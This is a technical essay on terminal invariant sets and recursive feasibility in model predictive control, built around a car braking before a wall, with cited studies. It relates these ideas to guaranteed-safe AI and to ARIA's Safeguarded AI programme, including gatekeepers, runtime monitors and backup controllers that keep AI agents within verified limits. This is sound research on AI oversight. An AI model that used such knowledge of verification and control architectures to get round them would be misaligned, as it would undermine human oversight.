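# Terminal invariant sets and recursive feasibility, and whether society-scale AI safety can use them

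## Why a safe short plan can lead to an unavoidable failure

A controller that plans only a few steps ahead can follow a series of plans that are each safe as far as they go and still reach a state with no safe plan left. In control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as vehicles, chemical plants and power grids, one way to prevent this is to require every plan to end in a terminal invariant set. This is a set of states that the system never has to leave. The requirement matters most when plans are short. It gives the controller recursive feasibility, which means that if a permitted plan exists now, one will exist at every later step.

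AI safety has a similar problem. Some researchers propose letting powerful AI systems act only when a mathematical argument shows that the action is acceptable. These arguments are easier to make for short periods than for long ones. Whether a series of short guarantees provides lasting safety depends on the state of the world at the end of each period.

### A car, a wall and a two-second plan

A car is 60 m from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s. In each 1 s step, a program picks one acceleration from −5 m/s² (full braking) to +5 m/s².

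Two numbers describe the situation, the distance *d* to the wall and the speed *v*. Together they make up the *state*: the variables that, with future actions and any outside influences, determine what the system does next. The acceleration *a* is the *action*. Holding *a* for one step gives

new *d* = *d* − *v* − *a*/2  and  new *v* = *v* + *a*.

A *constraint* is a condition on the state or the action that must hold at every step. Here the constraints are that *d* must not fall below zero and *a* must stay within its limits.

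The program uses model predictive control (MPC). It plans a fixed number of steps ahead, called the *horizon*, carries out only the first action, then measures the new state and plans again. Fink (2021), in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, writes each round as an optimisation in which the program chooses all the actions in the horizon together to minimise an objective function while meeting every constraint. Fink lists direct handling of constraints as an advantage of the method.

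If the car's planner has a horizon of two steps, ranks plans by speed, and must avoid the wall only within that horizon, its best plan is to accelerate fully twice. The car would cover 22.5 m and then 27.5 m, ending 10 m short of the wall. This plan satisfies every constraint, so the program carries out the first action. One second later it searches for a new two-step plan, but the car would now hit the wall even under full braking.

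| Time | The first plan: full acceleration | What full braking can do after the first second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m away, 20 m/s | |
| 1 s | 37.5 m away, 25 m/s | 37.5 m away, 25 m/s |
| 2 s | 10 m away, 30 m/s | 15 m away, 20 m/s |
| 3 s | | 2.5 m past the wall |

The last entry ignores the wall, of course. The real car hits it at about 16 m/s.

The planner made no arithmetic error, and its plan met every constraint but ended in a state with no safe continuation. A car ten metres from a wall can stop in time at walking pace but not at 30 m/s, and the constraint treats these states alike because it covers only distance. The crash was still avoidable at the start. Full braking from 20 m/s takes 40 m, and coasting through the first second would have left exactly that much road, so any acceleration during that second made the crash unavoidable.

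A planner with a shorter horizon detects the problem later. The two-step planner runs out of permitted plans after one second. A one-step planner in the same car would still have a permitted action then, because full braking would leave the car 15 m from the wall, but it would have none a second later. By that time the crash would have been unavoidable for a full second without the planner detecting it.

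A planner that looks further ahead can fail in the same way. A third step would rule out this particular plan, because three seconds of full acceleration cover 82.5 m. But suppose a car with a three-step planner is doing 40 m/s, 170 m from the wall. It needs 160 m to stop, so it can still avoid the wall. The planner also permits full acceleration, which covers only 142.5 m in three seconds. After one second of accelerating, the car needs 202.5 m to stop and has 127.5 m left. For a car with a known top speed, a horizon longer than the longest possible stopping time would prevent this failure. That solution requires that the car can stop and that somebody knows how long stopping takes.

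The failure does not depend on rewarding speed. In an example from Fink's tutorial, the objective penalises distance from the centre of the permitted region, so the planner's goal is to bring the system back to rest there. Position and velocity must each stay between −10 and 10, and acceleration between −20 and 20. Each step lasts 0.05 time units, and the horizon is five steps. The system starts at position 7.3, moving outwards at 10. The first five optimisations all have solutions, although the last state predicted in the fifth already lies on the edge of the permitted region. The sixth has no solution, so the simulation stops with a solver error, whereas a real car would still be moving.

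### Guaranteed-safe AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals with a common architecture. In each proposal, three components together produce a quantitative safety guarantee for the AI system.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. It must represent its own uncertainty, including the kind that can't be given probabilities (Knightian uncertainty). The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and its risk levels should ideally come from collective deliberation. The *verifier* supplies checkable evidence that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. This may be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or a weaker guarantee that an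 estimate converges on the right answer as computation increases. The position paper grades verifiers from 0 to 10 and requires level 8 or above for strong guarantees, which excludes all testing that cannot quantify what it leaves uncovered.

The car example has a simple version of all three. The two equations of motion are a world model, "the distance does not fall below zero in the next two steps" is a specification, and adding 22.5 to 27.5 is verification. The fatal plan meets this specification and gets a valid certificate. One second later no plan meets it, so an architecture that blocks unverified actions would block every action. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe, and ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. No backup can do that once the distance is 37.5 m and the speed is 25 m/s.

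Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification, which seems at first to exclude such cases. They also give long horizons as one reason to use models. Tests give evidence about the inputs tested, but inputs drift over a long deployment, especially when the AI system changes its surroundings.

But a guarantee based on a world model also weakens over longer horizons, and the position paper gives a formula for how fast. Suppose that a policy provably meets its specification for *n* steps according to the world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. Then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 90% for a hundred steps and 37% for a thousand. If a step is a day, a thousand steps is less than three years.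 The true probability may be much higher, but only the lower bound is guaranteed. Longer horizons also make verification more complex, which is one reason the paper suggests deploying some systems for a finite period and verifying them again before the next.

A more basic objection is that the world may be too complicated to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include uncertainty about itself, that every safety strategy relies on some beliefs about the world, and that the AI systems people fear most could carry out complicated plans reliably, which presupposes that good models are possible. The last reply is weaker than it appears, because a model accurate enough for carrying out a plan may be far from accurate enough for verifying safety. An AI system carrying out a plan needs only one route that works and can correct itself along the way, while a verifier has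 to bound what happens on every route the model allows.

How much this problem matters depends on the application, and the paper's eight examples vary widely. It matters least when translating a program from one language to another, such as from C to Rust. The specification is that the two programs do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain classes of security hole, and the world model consists of the permitted inputs and an attacker's powers. Once somebody has proved the translation correct for all permitted inputs, the proof still holds in every later period. The problem matters more for household robots, medical diagnosis, allocating computing power in data centres, screening DNA orders for sequences that could help to make a pathogen, and self-driving cars, which have runtime monitors to check whether the world model's assumptions still hold.

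As an ambitious illustration, the paper briefly describes an AI "climate agent". It would generate geoengineering schemes that verifiably stabilise the climate without compromising the health of the ecosystem, relative to a model of climate dynamics under various interventions. Unlike a car journey, which ends when the car is parked, a climate intervention has no safe stopping point. A scheme that keeps temperatures within limits for thirty years could leave the climate in a state where no action can keep them within limits in the thirty-first, just as a car 10 m from a wall may be unable to stop in time.

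### The ARIA programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to turn part of this agenda into working systems. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59m in funding, began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The programme's aims have changed a good deal since it began.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original programme thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep that agent within agreed specifications. The programme would demonstrate it on at least one real problem, with electricity balancing, supply chains and clinical trials among the candidates. Success was also meant to influence rival developers, who might find it rational to use frontier AI only with quantitative guarantees if scientists came to agree that such AI was feasible within 15 years and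 profitable enough in the meantime. For the AI controllers, Dalrymple called for "finite-horizon safety guarantees", with a backup policy for when verification fails.

ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the plan first, cancelling the selection of a team for it. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that each frontier model of the past twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would arrive anyway, and that he would probably have picked none of the applicant teams.

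Nora Ammann then replaced Dalrymple as programme director, while he stayed on as technical adviser, and her own thesis for the programme followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the £18m once earmarked for fine-tuning AI models has moved to tooling, an open-source kit that lets many AI agents write mathematical models, specifications and proofs for people to audit. She also judges that a timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme therefore now focuses on societal resilience, making the software, hardware and infrastructure that people depend on harder to break, with cybersecurity as the first priority.

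ARIA's funding has shifted towards cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22m, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android phones. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice describes a rolling call that offered £2.5m to £3.5m per team, with 31 October 2026 as one cut-off for proposals. ARIA has dropped the planned second phase of funding for cyber-physical applications, where software controls physical processes, although the first-phase projects will run to completion. ARIA says it dropped the phase because AI progress has falsified the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk, dual-use AI from being openly available.

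The change of direction is easy to defend as a way to reduce risk soon, but it is awkward for the question of lasting safety because it moves the work to software, where short horizons cause a verifier the least trouble. A proof about a program can cover every case and every order of execution, however long the program runs. The cancelled funding phase was for applications like power grids and supply chains, where the handover from one verified period to the next would have had physical consequences.

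Ammann still describes systems made up of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the combination, and ARIA still names grid balancing as a possible demonstration. For climate, epidemiology and the macroeconomy, however, her thesis sets a much more modest goal, which "is not certified autonomy" but scientific models that are easier to audit and combine. She accepts that verification in these fields may have to check consistency where it cannot check correctness.

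Better tools will make each certificate easier to produce and may extend the period it covers. Faster proving alone would not have prevented the car's failure, because its two-step certificate was already correct. If verifiers can cover only short horizons, what must be true of the state at the end of each verified period?

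## How to find a set of states that can be held forever

Each verified period must end in a state from which the controller can keep meeting the constraints forever. Whether a state has this property depends on the states it can lead to, so engineers look for sets of such states rather than testing states one at a time.

A set *C* of permitted states is *control-invariant* if the controller can always keep the state inside it. Write *x* for the state, *u* for the action and *f*(*x*, *u*) for the state one step later. Then *C* is control-invariant when

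for every *x* in *C* there is a permitted *u* such that *f*(*x*, *u*) is also in *C*.

The condition covers only one step, but it ensures that the state can be kept in *C* forever, because a suitable action returns the state to *C*, where the condition applies again. Other actions may lead out of the set, so the controller has to choose one that doesn't.

A system can have many control-invariant sets. For a car, the states in which it is parked form one, since a parked car can stay parked. The union of any two such sets is also control-invariant, because the controller can keep using the actions that worked in each original set. The union of all of them is the largest, called the *viability kernel*. It contains every state from which the controller can meet the constraints forever, because the states along any endless permitted path form a control-invariant set. From any state outside the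 kernel, the system will eventually break a constraint whatever the controller does, even if it breaks none today.

The kernel can also be empty. An aircraft with a finite fuel supply and nowhere to land has no state that is safe forever, however well the pilot flies.

### The car's braking set

Suppose that the car's strongest braking is *b* m/s² and that the car stays at rest once it has stopped. From speed *v*, full braking takes *v*²/(2*b*) metres. The natural candidate for a safe set is therefore every state with

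*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*).

To check that this set is control-invariant, apply full braking for one second. The distance to the wall becomes *d* − *v* + *b*/2 and the speed becomes *v* − *b*. The stopping distance from the new speed is

(*v* − *b*)²/(2*b*) = *v*²/(2*b*) − *v* + *b*/2.

The distance to the wall and the stopping distance have changed by the same amount, so the difference between them is unchanged. If it was zero or more at the start of the second, it still is at the end. A car moving slower than *b* stops during the second, after *v*²/(2*b*) metres, and stays there. Full braking therefore keeps the car in the set.

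The braking set is the viability kernel because no larger set would work. A car outside it doesn't have enough road left to stop, even with full braking.

With *b* = 5, the condition is *d* ≥ *v*²/10. The car had 20 m to spare at the start of the fatal two-second plan, but was 25 m short after one second of full acceleration.

The proof is short because it starts with a formula to test. Checking a proposed set is often much easier than finding one, and for most systems nobody can write down an equivalent of the stopping-distance formula.

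### Deleting states until nothing changes

The standard algorithm finds the kernel without a formula. It starts with all permitted states. In each round it deletes every state from which no permitted action leads to a remaining state, and it stops when a round deletes nothing. The remaining states then form a control-invariant set by definition. They include the whole kernel, because every kernel state has a permitted action leading to a kernel state and so is never deleted.

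For a car with a top speed of 40 m/s, the first round removes the states in which the car would hit the wall within a second even under full braking, including the state at the end of the fatal plan. The second round removes the state after that plan's first action. The table shows how far from the wall the car must be for its state to remain after a given number of rounds.

| Rounds | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s | At 40 m/s |
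|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 m | 27.5 m | 37.5 m |
| 2 | 30 m | 50 m | 70 m |
| 4 | 40 m | 80 m | 120 m |
| 8 | 40 m | 90 m | 160 m |

A ninth round deletes nothing. Until then, the set after *k* rounds contains the states from which the car can avoid the wall for *k* seconds. These are also the states where a planner with a *k*-step horizon and no terminal set still finds a permitted plan. Stopping early can only overstate safety, because further rounds only delete states. An engineer who stopped after four rounds would have the right stopping distance at 20 m/s but would underestimate it by 40 m at 40 m/s.

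Even infinitely many rounds can leave states that cannot be held forever. Suppose that a controller must first pick any whole number, and that the system fails after that many steps. Round *k* never removes the starting state, because the controller could pick a number larger than *k*, but the system eventually fails whichever number it picks.

Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, constructed examples in which some states survive every round but cannot be held forever. The states that survive every round are those from which a controller can last for any finite number of steps fixed in advance, but the control law may have to change with that number. He proved that the gap disappears under a compactness condition, which holds, for example, when the dynamics are continuous and the permitted states and actions form closed and bounded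 sets. With finitely many states and actions, as in any computer implementation, the algorithm finishes after finitely many rounds. Bertsekas also showed that the controller needs no clock or memory, because if a control law that changes over time can hold the state in a region forever, so can a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state.

### Growing outward from a known safe set

A second algorithm works in the opposite direction. It starts from a small set already known to be control-invariant, and each round adds every permitted state from which some action leads into the set. For the car, the parked states are an obvious start. The first round adds states in which the car is moving at up to 5 m/s and has enough road to stop, and the fourth extends this to 20 m/s.

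Every set the algorithm produces is control-invariant, because each new state has an action that leads to a state already in the set. An engineer who stops after four rounds will reject a car doing 25 m/s with a kilometre of clear road ahead, but every car that passes can be kept safe forever. The algorithm can miss safe states no matter how long it runs. A satellite in a stable orbit may be unable to land, so a set grown outward from the landed states would never include it.

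Fink applies this algorithm to the system whose planner found no feasible plan at its sixth optimisation, starting the algorithm from the state at rest in the centre of the permitted region. The resulting set is the original box of permitted positions and velocities with some corners cut off by straight lines. The failed run started on the edge of this set, so the planner had almost no slack at the start.

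Every state that deletion removes is unsafe, but if the algorithm stops early, some of the states it leaves may be unsafe too. Outward growth adds only safe states, though stopping early may leave some out. Anyone who has to certify a system from an unfinished computation should therefore use outward growth, or run both algorithms and treat states that have been neither removed nor added as unsafe until more rounds settle them.

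Program verification has a similar pair of methods. *Bounded checking* explores every execution of a program up to a fixed number of steps, much as *k* rounds of deletion do. It is good at finding bugs, but a 32-bit counter that goes up by one per request passes a check of the first million requests and still overflows after about 4.3 billion. To prove safety for any number of steps, a verifier needs an *inductive invariant*, a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out failure.

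The original safety requirement is often not inductive. For example, a program might start with *x* = 0, repeatedly add 2, and be required never to reach *x* = 7. The property "*x* is not 7" holds throughout the run, but adding 2 does not always preserve it, because it allows *x* = 5, which becomes 7. The stronger property "*x* is even" is inductive and excludes 7. In the car example, "the distance is not below zero" is also not preserved by every step, and the braking set corresponds to "*x* is even". However, a program's invariant must survive every step the program can take, whereas a control-invariant set needs, from each state, only one action that keeps the system in the set and a controller that takes it.

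### Where the idea came from

Control theorists first studied the problem over finite periods. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) looked for feedback that keeps an uncertain system in a specified region. A year later, Bertsekas removed the time limit. He called control-invariant sets "strongly reachable" and required the chosen action to work for every possible disturbance, a stronger property now called robust invariance.

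The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began viability theory, which gave the kernel its name, in 1976. He was trying to express mathematically the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. The theory's intended subjects included organisms, economies and institutions, which must stay within limits and often have no single controller. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) introduced it to a wider readership through the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. The idea of applying these sets to societies is therefore much older than guaranteed-safe AI.

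Engineers made the most progress on linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current variables and actions. *Linear systems with state and control constraints* (Gilbert and Tan, 1991) developed the theory of maximal output admissible sets. Such a set contains every starting state from which a system with a fixed control law never breaks a constraint.

### The cost of more variables

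With two variables, either algorithm runs easily on a grid. A hundred values for distance and a hundred for speed give 10⁴ cells. Each additional variable multiplies the number of cells by a hundred, so four variables need 10⁸ cells and six need 10¹².

A robot arm with three joints has six variables, a position and a velocity for each joint. If each motor had ten possible settings, one round of deletion would examine up to 10¹⁵ combinations of cell and action, which would take about twelve days at a billion combinations a second. An arm with seven joints would need 10²⁸ cells, which is far too many to examine.

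The grid introduces errors too, because each cell contains infinitely many states. A cautious version of the algorithm keeps a cell only if some single action takes every state in it to the remaining cells. This condition is harder to meet on a coarser grid, and if the grid is very coarse, the algorithm may delete most of a set that can in fact be held forever.

For linear systems, Bertsekas used ellipsoids, which are stretched spheres. In six variables, an ellipsoid around a known centre takes 21 numbers to describe instead of a trillion cells. Solving a matrix equation by repeated substitution gives both the ellipsoid and a linear control law that keeps the state inside it despite bounded disturbances. He showed that such ellipsoids exist whenever some linear feedback can make the system settle and the permitted actions are strong enough. An ellipsoid usually leaves out part of the kernel,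 but every state inside it is safe. However, neither robot arms nor systems on the scale of a society are linear.

### Learned sets for robot arms

For non-linear systems, some researchers now train a neural network to approximate the set. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated arm with three joints. The target set contains every state from which the arm can come to rest without breaking a constraint. An earlier method computes states on the boundary of this set, and the network learns from them to estimate the highest speed from which the arm can still stop in time. For the car, this speed would be √(2*bd*). The controller then lowers the estimate by a safety margin, which was 2% or 10% in the experiments.

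A learned set can include states that cannot be saved, or it can have holes where it leaves out safe states. Suppose that a network for the car wrongly allows speeds of only up to 10 m/s between 40 m and 50 m from the wall, and is correct everywhere else. A car 60 m away at 20 m/s is in the learned set, but every permitted action takes it out. Full braking leaves it 42.5 m away at 15 m/s after one second. The car is still safe there, and another second of braking brings it back into the set, 30 m away at 10 m/s. But a planner required to stay in the set would have found no permitted action at 60 m.

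Lunardi and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition. A set is *N-step control-invariant* if, from every state in it, the controller can stay in the set or return to it within *N* steps without breaking a constraint on the way. Ordinary control invariance is the case *N* = 1. They acknowledge that computing an N-step set exactly is as hard as computing an ordinary one, but an approximate set is more likely to meet the weaker condition than the ordinary one.

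Their planner looks 35 steps of 5 ms ahead. It finds the latest step at which the current plan is in the learned set, and requires the next plan to be in the set at that moment. This moment is a deadline that gets one step closer each time the planner runs, and is extended whenever a new plan is in the set at a later step. A penalty for ending outside the set encourages extensions. If the deadline arrives without an extension, a "safe abort" begins, in which a second processor computes a way to bring the arm to rest.

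Each controller in the test had to move the arm from the same 100 random starting positions to a target just short of the first joint's limit. A run failed if the arm violated a constraint.

| Controller | Failures in 100 runs, 2% margin | Failures in 100 runs, 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| No terminal set | 31 | 31 |
| Penalty for ending outside the learned set | 31 | 31 |
| The same penalty, with safe abort | 19 | 8 |
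| Required to end in the learned set, with safe abort | 22 | 9 |
| Receding constraint, with safe abort | 5 | 3 |

The receding-constraint controller also completed 77 tasks, against 69 for the controller without a terminal set. The penalty alone prevented no failures. Lunardi and colleagues prove that the fourth controller never breaks a constraint if the learned set lies entirely inside the true set and the abort computation finishes in time. The computation did finish in time, but the controller still failed 22 times. Failures fell to 9 with the larger margin, which suggests that the learned set included states from which the arm could not stop.

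The receding-constraint result depends on the assumption that the safe abort can find a stopping trajectory within one 5 ms step. The computation took up to 80 ms, but the simulation ignored this delay.

*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single planning problem with up to 35 solved at the same time. Each problem requires the arm to be in the learned set at a different step, and the controller uses the solution that is in the set at the latest step. In 500 simulations per margin, the failure rate fell from 13.4% with a 2% margin to 1.8% with a 15% one.

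Most of this improvement came from the larger margin. With a 2% margin, the older receding-constraint controller failed 11.6% of the time, slightly less often than the parallel one. With a 15% margin, it failed 2.4% of the time, slightly more often than the parallel one. Parallel computing had a clearer benefit for task completion, which was 11.6 percentage points higher with the new controller at the largest margin. Fontanari and colleagues also assumed that the abort computation fits into 5 ms, yet the aborts still failed 91% of the time with the smallest margin and 37% with the largest.

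The parallel controller's aborts failed so often partly because it started them closer to a joint limit. With the 2% margin, the first joint was closer to its limit, on average, than when the older receding-constraint controller began its aborts, only 65% of which failed. A better optimiser makes fuller use of the states a learned set permits, including those the set wrongly includes. A network that is accurate for typical states may therefore be much less accurate for the states the controller actually visits. This concern also applies to sets learned for language-model agents.

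When the set is exactly invariant, one check that a plan ends inside it covers everything that follows. A learned set provides only a failure rate for the starting states and tasks tested. The best result here is a failure rate of 1.8%, or nine failures in 500 runs, and no run lasted more than three seconds before any abort. The task was deliberately difficult, so ordinary use might be safer, but a controller that plans every 5 ms relies on its set about 17 million times a day. Neither paper includes disturbances or tests a real robot, so any mismatch between the model and the world would add to these errors.

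Larger margins reduce the errors but do not prove that none remain. Lunardi and colleagues hope to use robust optimisation to certify that a learned set is *N*-step invariant. That would separate finding the set from checking it, as the algebra did for the car, so it would not matter that a neural network produced the set.

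## How a terminal set makes every later plan feasible

A control-invariant set protects a system only if the planner's plans lead into it. To ensure this, model predictive control adds one constraint that every plan must end in the terminal set *T*.

Suppose that the horizon is *n* steps. From the measured state *x*, the planner chooses actions *u*₀ to *u*ₙ₋₁, and the model predicts the resulting states *x*₀ to *x*ₙ. The planner minimises

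ℓ(*x*₀, *u*₀) + … + ℓ(*x*ₙ₋₁, *u*ₙ₋₁) + *F*(*x*ₙ),

where ℓ is the cost of one step and *F* is a terminal cost that depends on where the plan ends. The plan must meet four conditions:

1. *x*₀ = *x*.
2. *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ) at every step.
3. Every state and every action is permitted.
4. *x*ₙ is in *T*.

The planner that drove the car into the wall had only the first three.

### The shifted plan

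The proof of recursive feasibility builds the next permitted plan out of the current one. Take the current plan, drop the action that the controller has just carried out, and add one action at the end. Because *x*ₙ is in *T* and *T* is control-invariant, there is a permitted action *û* that keeps the state in *T*. The new plan is

*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ₋₁, *û*,

and it passes through the states *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and then *f*(*x*ₙ, *û*). It meets all four conditions:

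1. It starts in the right place, because an exact model predicted *x*₁ correctly.
2. It follows the model at every step, since each state comes from the one before.
3. The old plan kept *u*₁ to *u*ₙ₋₁ and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ₋₁ within the constraints. The action *û* is permitted by choice, and *x*ₙ is permitted because *T* lies inside the constraints.
4. It ends in *T*, because *û* keeps the state there.

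The same argument then applies at every later step. Fink presents it for linear systems, but it doesn't depend on linearity. The controller can replace the shifted plan with any better plan that meets the four conditions, and that plan can be shifted in turn.

The proof assumes an exact model and perfect measurement, because a car that rolls half a metre further than predicted is not at *x*₁. It also assumes that *T* is invariant under the actions the system can really take. If an engineer computes a braking set for brakes of 5 m/s² and the car's brakes deliver only 4, there may be no *û* to add. A permitted plan must exist at the start, since no choice of *T* can create one for a car that is 30 m from a wall and travelling at 20 m/s. Finally, the constraints must match those used in planning. If a lorry pulls out in front of the wall, the car may hit it while following the shifted plan.

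None of these assumptions concerns the objective, so the guarantee holds whether the planner optimizes for speed, comfort or something its designers never intended, as long as it respects the constraints. That makes the method attractive for AI systems whose goals nobody fully knows.

### The car with a terminal constraint

Take the car at 60 m and 20 m/s again, with its two-step planner, and require every plan to end in the braking set *d* ≥ *v*²/10. Braking fully in the second step leaves the most room for acceleration in the first. If the first acceleration is *a*, the car then ends the plan 22.5 − 1.5*a* metres from the wall at a speed of 15 + *a*. The terminal constraint is

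22.5 − 1.5*a* ≥ (15 + *a*)²/10,

which simplifies to 4.5*a* + *a*²/10 ≤ 0. No positive *a* satisfies this, so the largest permitted first acceleration is zero.

A planner that tries to cover as much ground as possible therefore coasts for a second and then brakes.

| Time | Distance to the wall | Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 20 m/s | 40 m |
| 1 s | 40 m | 20 m/s | 40 m |
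| 2 s | 22.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m |
| 3 s | 10 m | 10 m/s | 10 m |
| 4 s | 2.5 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m |
| 5 s | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m |

After the first second, the car needs all the remaining road to stop, so the only permitted plan is the shifted one, which is to keep braking. The car stops exactly at the wall. A planner that ranked plans by their final speed would also be safe, but it would brake first and accelerate slightly in the second step. Neither planner has any margin for model error, so a sensible designer would use a smaller set.

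### What a longer horizon buys

Standstill is also control-invariant, and it needs no stopping-distance formula. But if standstill is the terminal set, every plan must bring the car to rest within the horizon.

Two steps of braking slow the car by at most 10 m/s, so a two-step planner has no permitted plan at 20 m/s, even with a kilometre of clear road. A four-step planner has exactly one permitted plan, which is to brake fully throughout and stop 20 m short of the wall. A planner needs five steps to let the car coast for the first second, which the two-step planner with the braking set allowed.

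More generally, an *n*-step planner can start from any state in the set produced by growing *T* outward *n* times. A small terminal set therefore needs a longer horizon than a large one to cover as many starting states. Lunardi and colleagues note that using states of rest as the terminal set avoids a difficult computation, but may drastically shrink the set of states from which the planner can work.

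If *T* is the viability kernel, a longer horizon adds no safe starting states. Any state from which a permitted plan reaches the kernel is already in the kernel, because the controller could follow the plan and then stay in the kernel. With the braking set as *T*, a one-step planner can keep the car safe from every state where that is possible. At 60 m and 20 m/s, it limits the first acceleration to zero.

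An engineer can therefore either compute a large terminal set in advance or lengthen the horizon, which adds computation at every step. Even with a large set, a longer horizon tends to improve performance. A one-step planner whose objective rewards speed will accelerate to the edge of the braking set and then brake as hard as it can, whereas a planner with a longer horizon can give up some speed earlier to stop more smoothly.

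### How the method became standard

Early versions ended every plan at a single point. In *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Feedback Laws for a General Class of Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (1988), Keerthi and Gilbert required the state to be exactly zero at the end of the horizon, meaning at rest at the target. They credit Thomas and Barraud with recognising, for linear systems, that this endpoint is a terminal set that moves forward with the plan.

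Keerthi and Gilbert extended the idea to non-linear systems with constraints on states and actions. The constraints could change over time, but only on a schedule known in advance. The horizon could also change, but it could shrink by at most one step at a time, because the old plan is one step shorter once its first action is removed. They proved that the controller's total cost approaches the best possible infinite-horizon cost as the horizon grows.

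One of their examples uses the car's equations of motion, but has no wall and limits acceleration to 1 in either direction. The system starts 15 units from the target and approaches it at a speed of 10, too fast to stop before reaching it. A planner with a 30-step horizon brought it almost exactly to rest at the target in 26 steps. A simpler controller, which applied a linear rule and capped acceleration at the limit, took 72 steps.

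A single endpoint is hard to use with non-linear systems, because a solver would need infinitely many iterations to reach it exactly. Michalska and Mayne replaced the point with a region in 1993, and their controller switched to a simple local rule once the state was inside. *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability* (Chen and Allgöwer, 1998) removed the switch. Its terminal region is an ellipsoid around the target, and a linear rule would keep the non-linear system inside it. The controller never applies this rule, which is used only to show that a suitable *û* exists.

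Chen and Allgöwer also used the terminal cost to guarantee progress. Recursive feasibility alone does not guarantee it, since a planner that leaves a car parked is recursively feasible. If *û* always reduces *F* by at least the cost of the step it adds, the shifted plan's cost is at most the old plan's cost minus ℓ(*x*₀, *u*₀), the cost of the step just taken. The best new plan's cost is no higher than the shifted plan's, so the optimal cost falls at every step until the system settles at the target.

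In tests from six starting states of an unstable two-variable system, a planner with the terminal region and terminal cost worked with a horizon of 1.5 time units. A planner without either was unstable at that horizon, and the shortest horizon that worked, found by trial and error, was 3.5. The simulations took 570 to 859 seconds of computing time with the terminal region and 1,492 to 1,724 without it. A planner that had to end exactly at the target took more than 5,000 seconds in the two cases with a reported time.

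The size of the region depended heavily on how they computed it. A simple bound on the non-linear part of the dynamics gave a tiny ellipse, and a more careful optimisation gave one with 28 times the area. They warn that strongly non-linear systems have smaller regions.

*Constrained model predictive control* (Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000), a survey that Mayne co-wrote, brought the variants together around a terminal set, a terminal cost and a local controller for use inside the set. Later papers mostly take the result for granted. *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (Jiang, Oravec and colleagues, 2019), for example, calls it well known.

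### Planning without a terminal set

Some planners use a long horizon and a suitable objective instead of a terminal set. If the objective penalizes each step more the further the system is from a safe resting state, the total penalty for staying far away grows with the horizon. With a long enough horizon, the plan with the lowest total penalty gets close to the resting state, where the controller can easily keep the system, so nobody has to compute a terminal set.

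Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann prove a version of this for non-linear systems in *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*. Their proof assumes local controllability, which means the controller can steer the system near the resting state. Then, for any limit on the lowest achievable infinite-horizon cost, a single finite horizon works for every starting state whose cost is within that limit.

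*Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* gives a sharper result for linear systems that feedback can stabilise, with quadratic costs and convex constraints (no holes or dents in the permitted region). For any closed and bounded set of states strictly inside the viability kernel, some horizon is long enough for every state in the set. States closer to the kernel's edge may need a longer horizon.

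The usual objection to relying on a long horizon is that nobody knows how long it has to be. Lunardi and colleagues raise this objection and add that computing with a sufficient horizon may take too long even if its length is known. The theorems also depend on the objective, unlike the shifted-plan proof. An objective that rewards speed does not reward ending near a resting state, and the same may be true of other goals an AI system pursues.

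For a car with a top speed of 40 m/s, the required horizon is easy to calculate: nine steps. Eight steps match the longest stopping time but are not enough. At 198 m from the wall and 40 m/s, an eight-step planner may coast for a second, because its plan then ends after seven seconds of braking with the car half a metre from the wall, still moving at 5 m/s. After coasting, the car is 158 m from the wall and needs 160 m to stop. A one-step planner avoids this mistake if its terminal set is the braking set.

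Without a known horizon, an engineer can still test whether a particular planner loses feasibility. Löfberg's *Oops! I cannot do it again* (2012) gives such a test for linear systems, based on Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, the lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction.

The car provides an example. One second into the fatal plan, it is 37.5 m from the wall at 25 m/s. If its next two accelerations are *a*₀ and *a*₁, avoiding the wall for two more seconds requires

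−12.5 − 1.5*a*₀ − 0.5*a*₁ ≥ 0.

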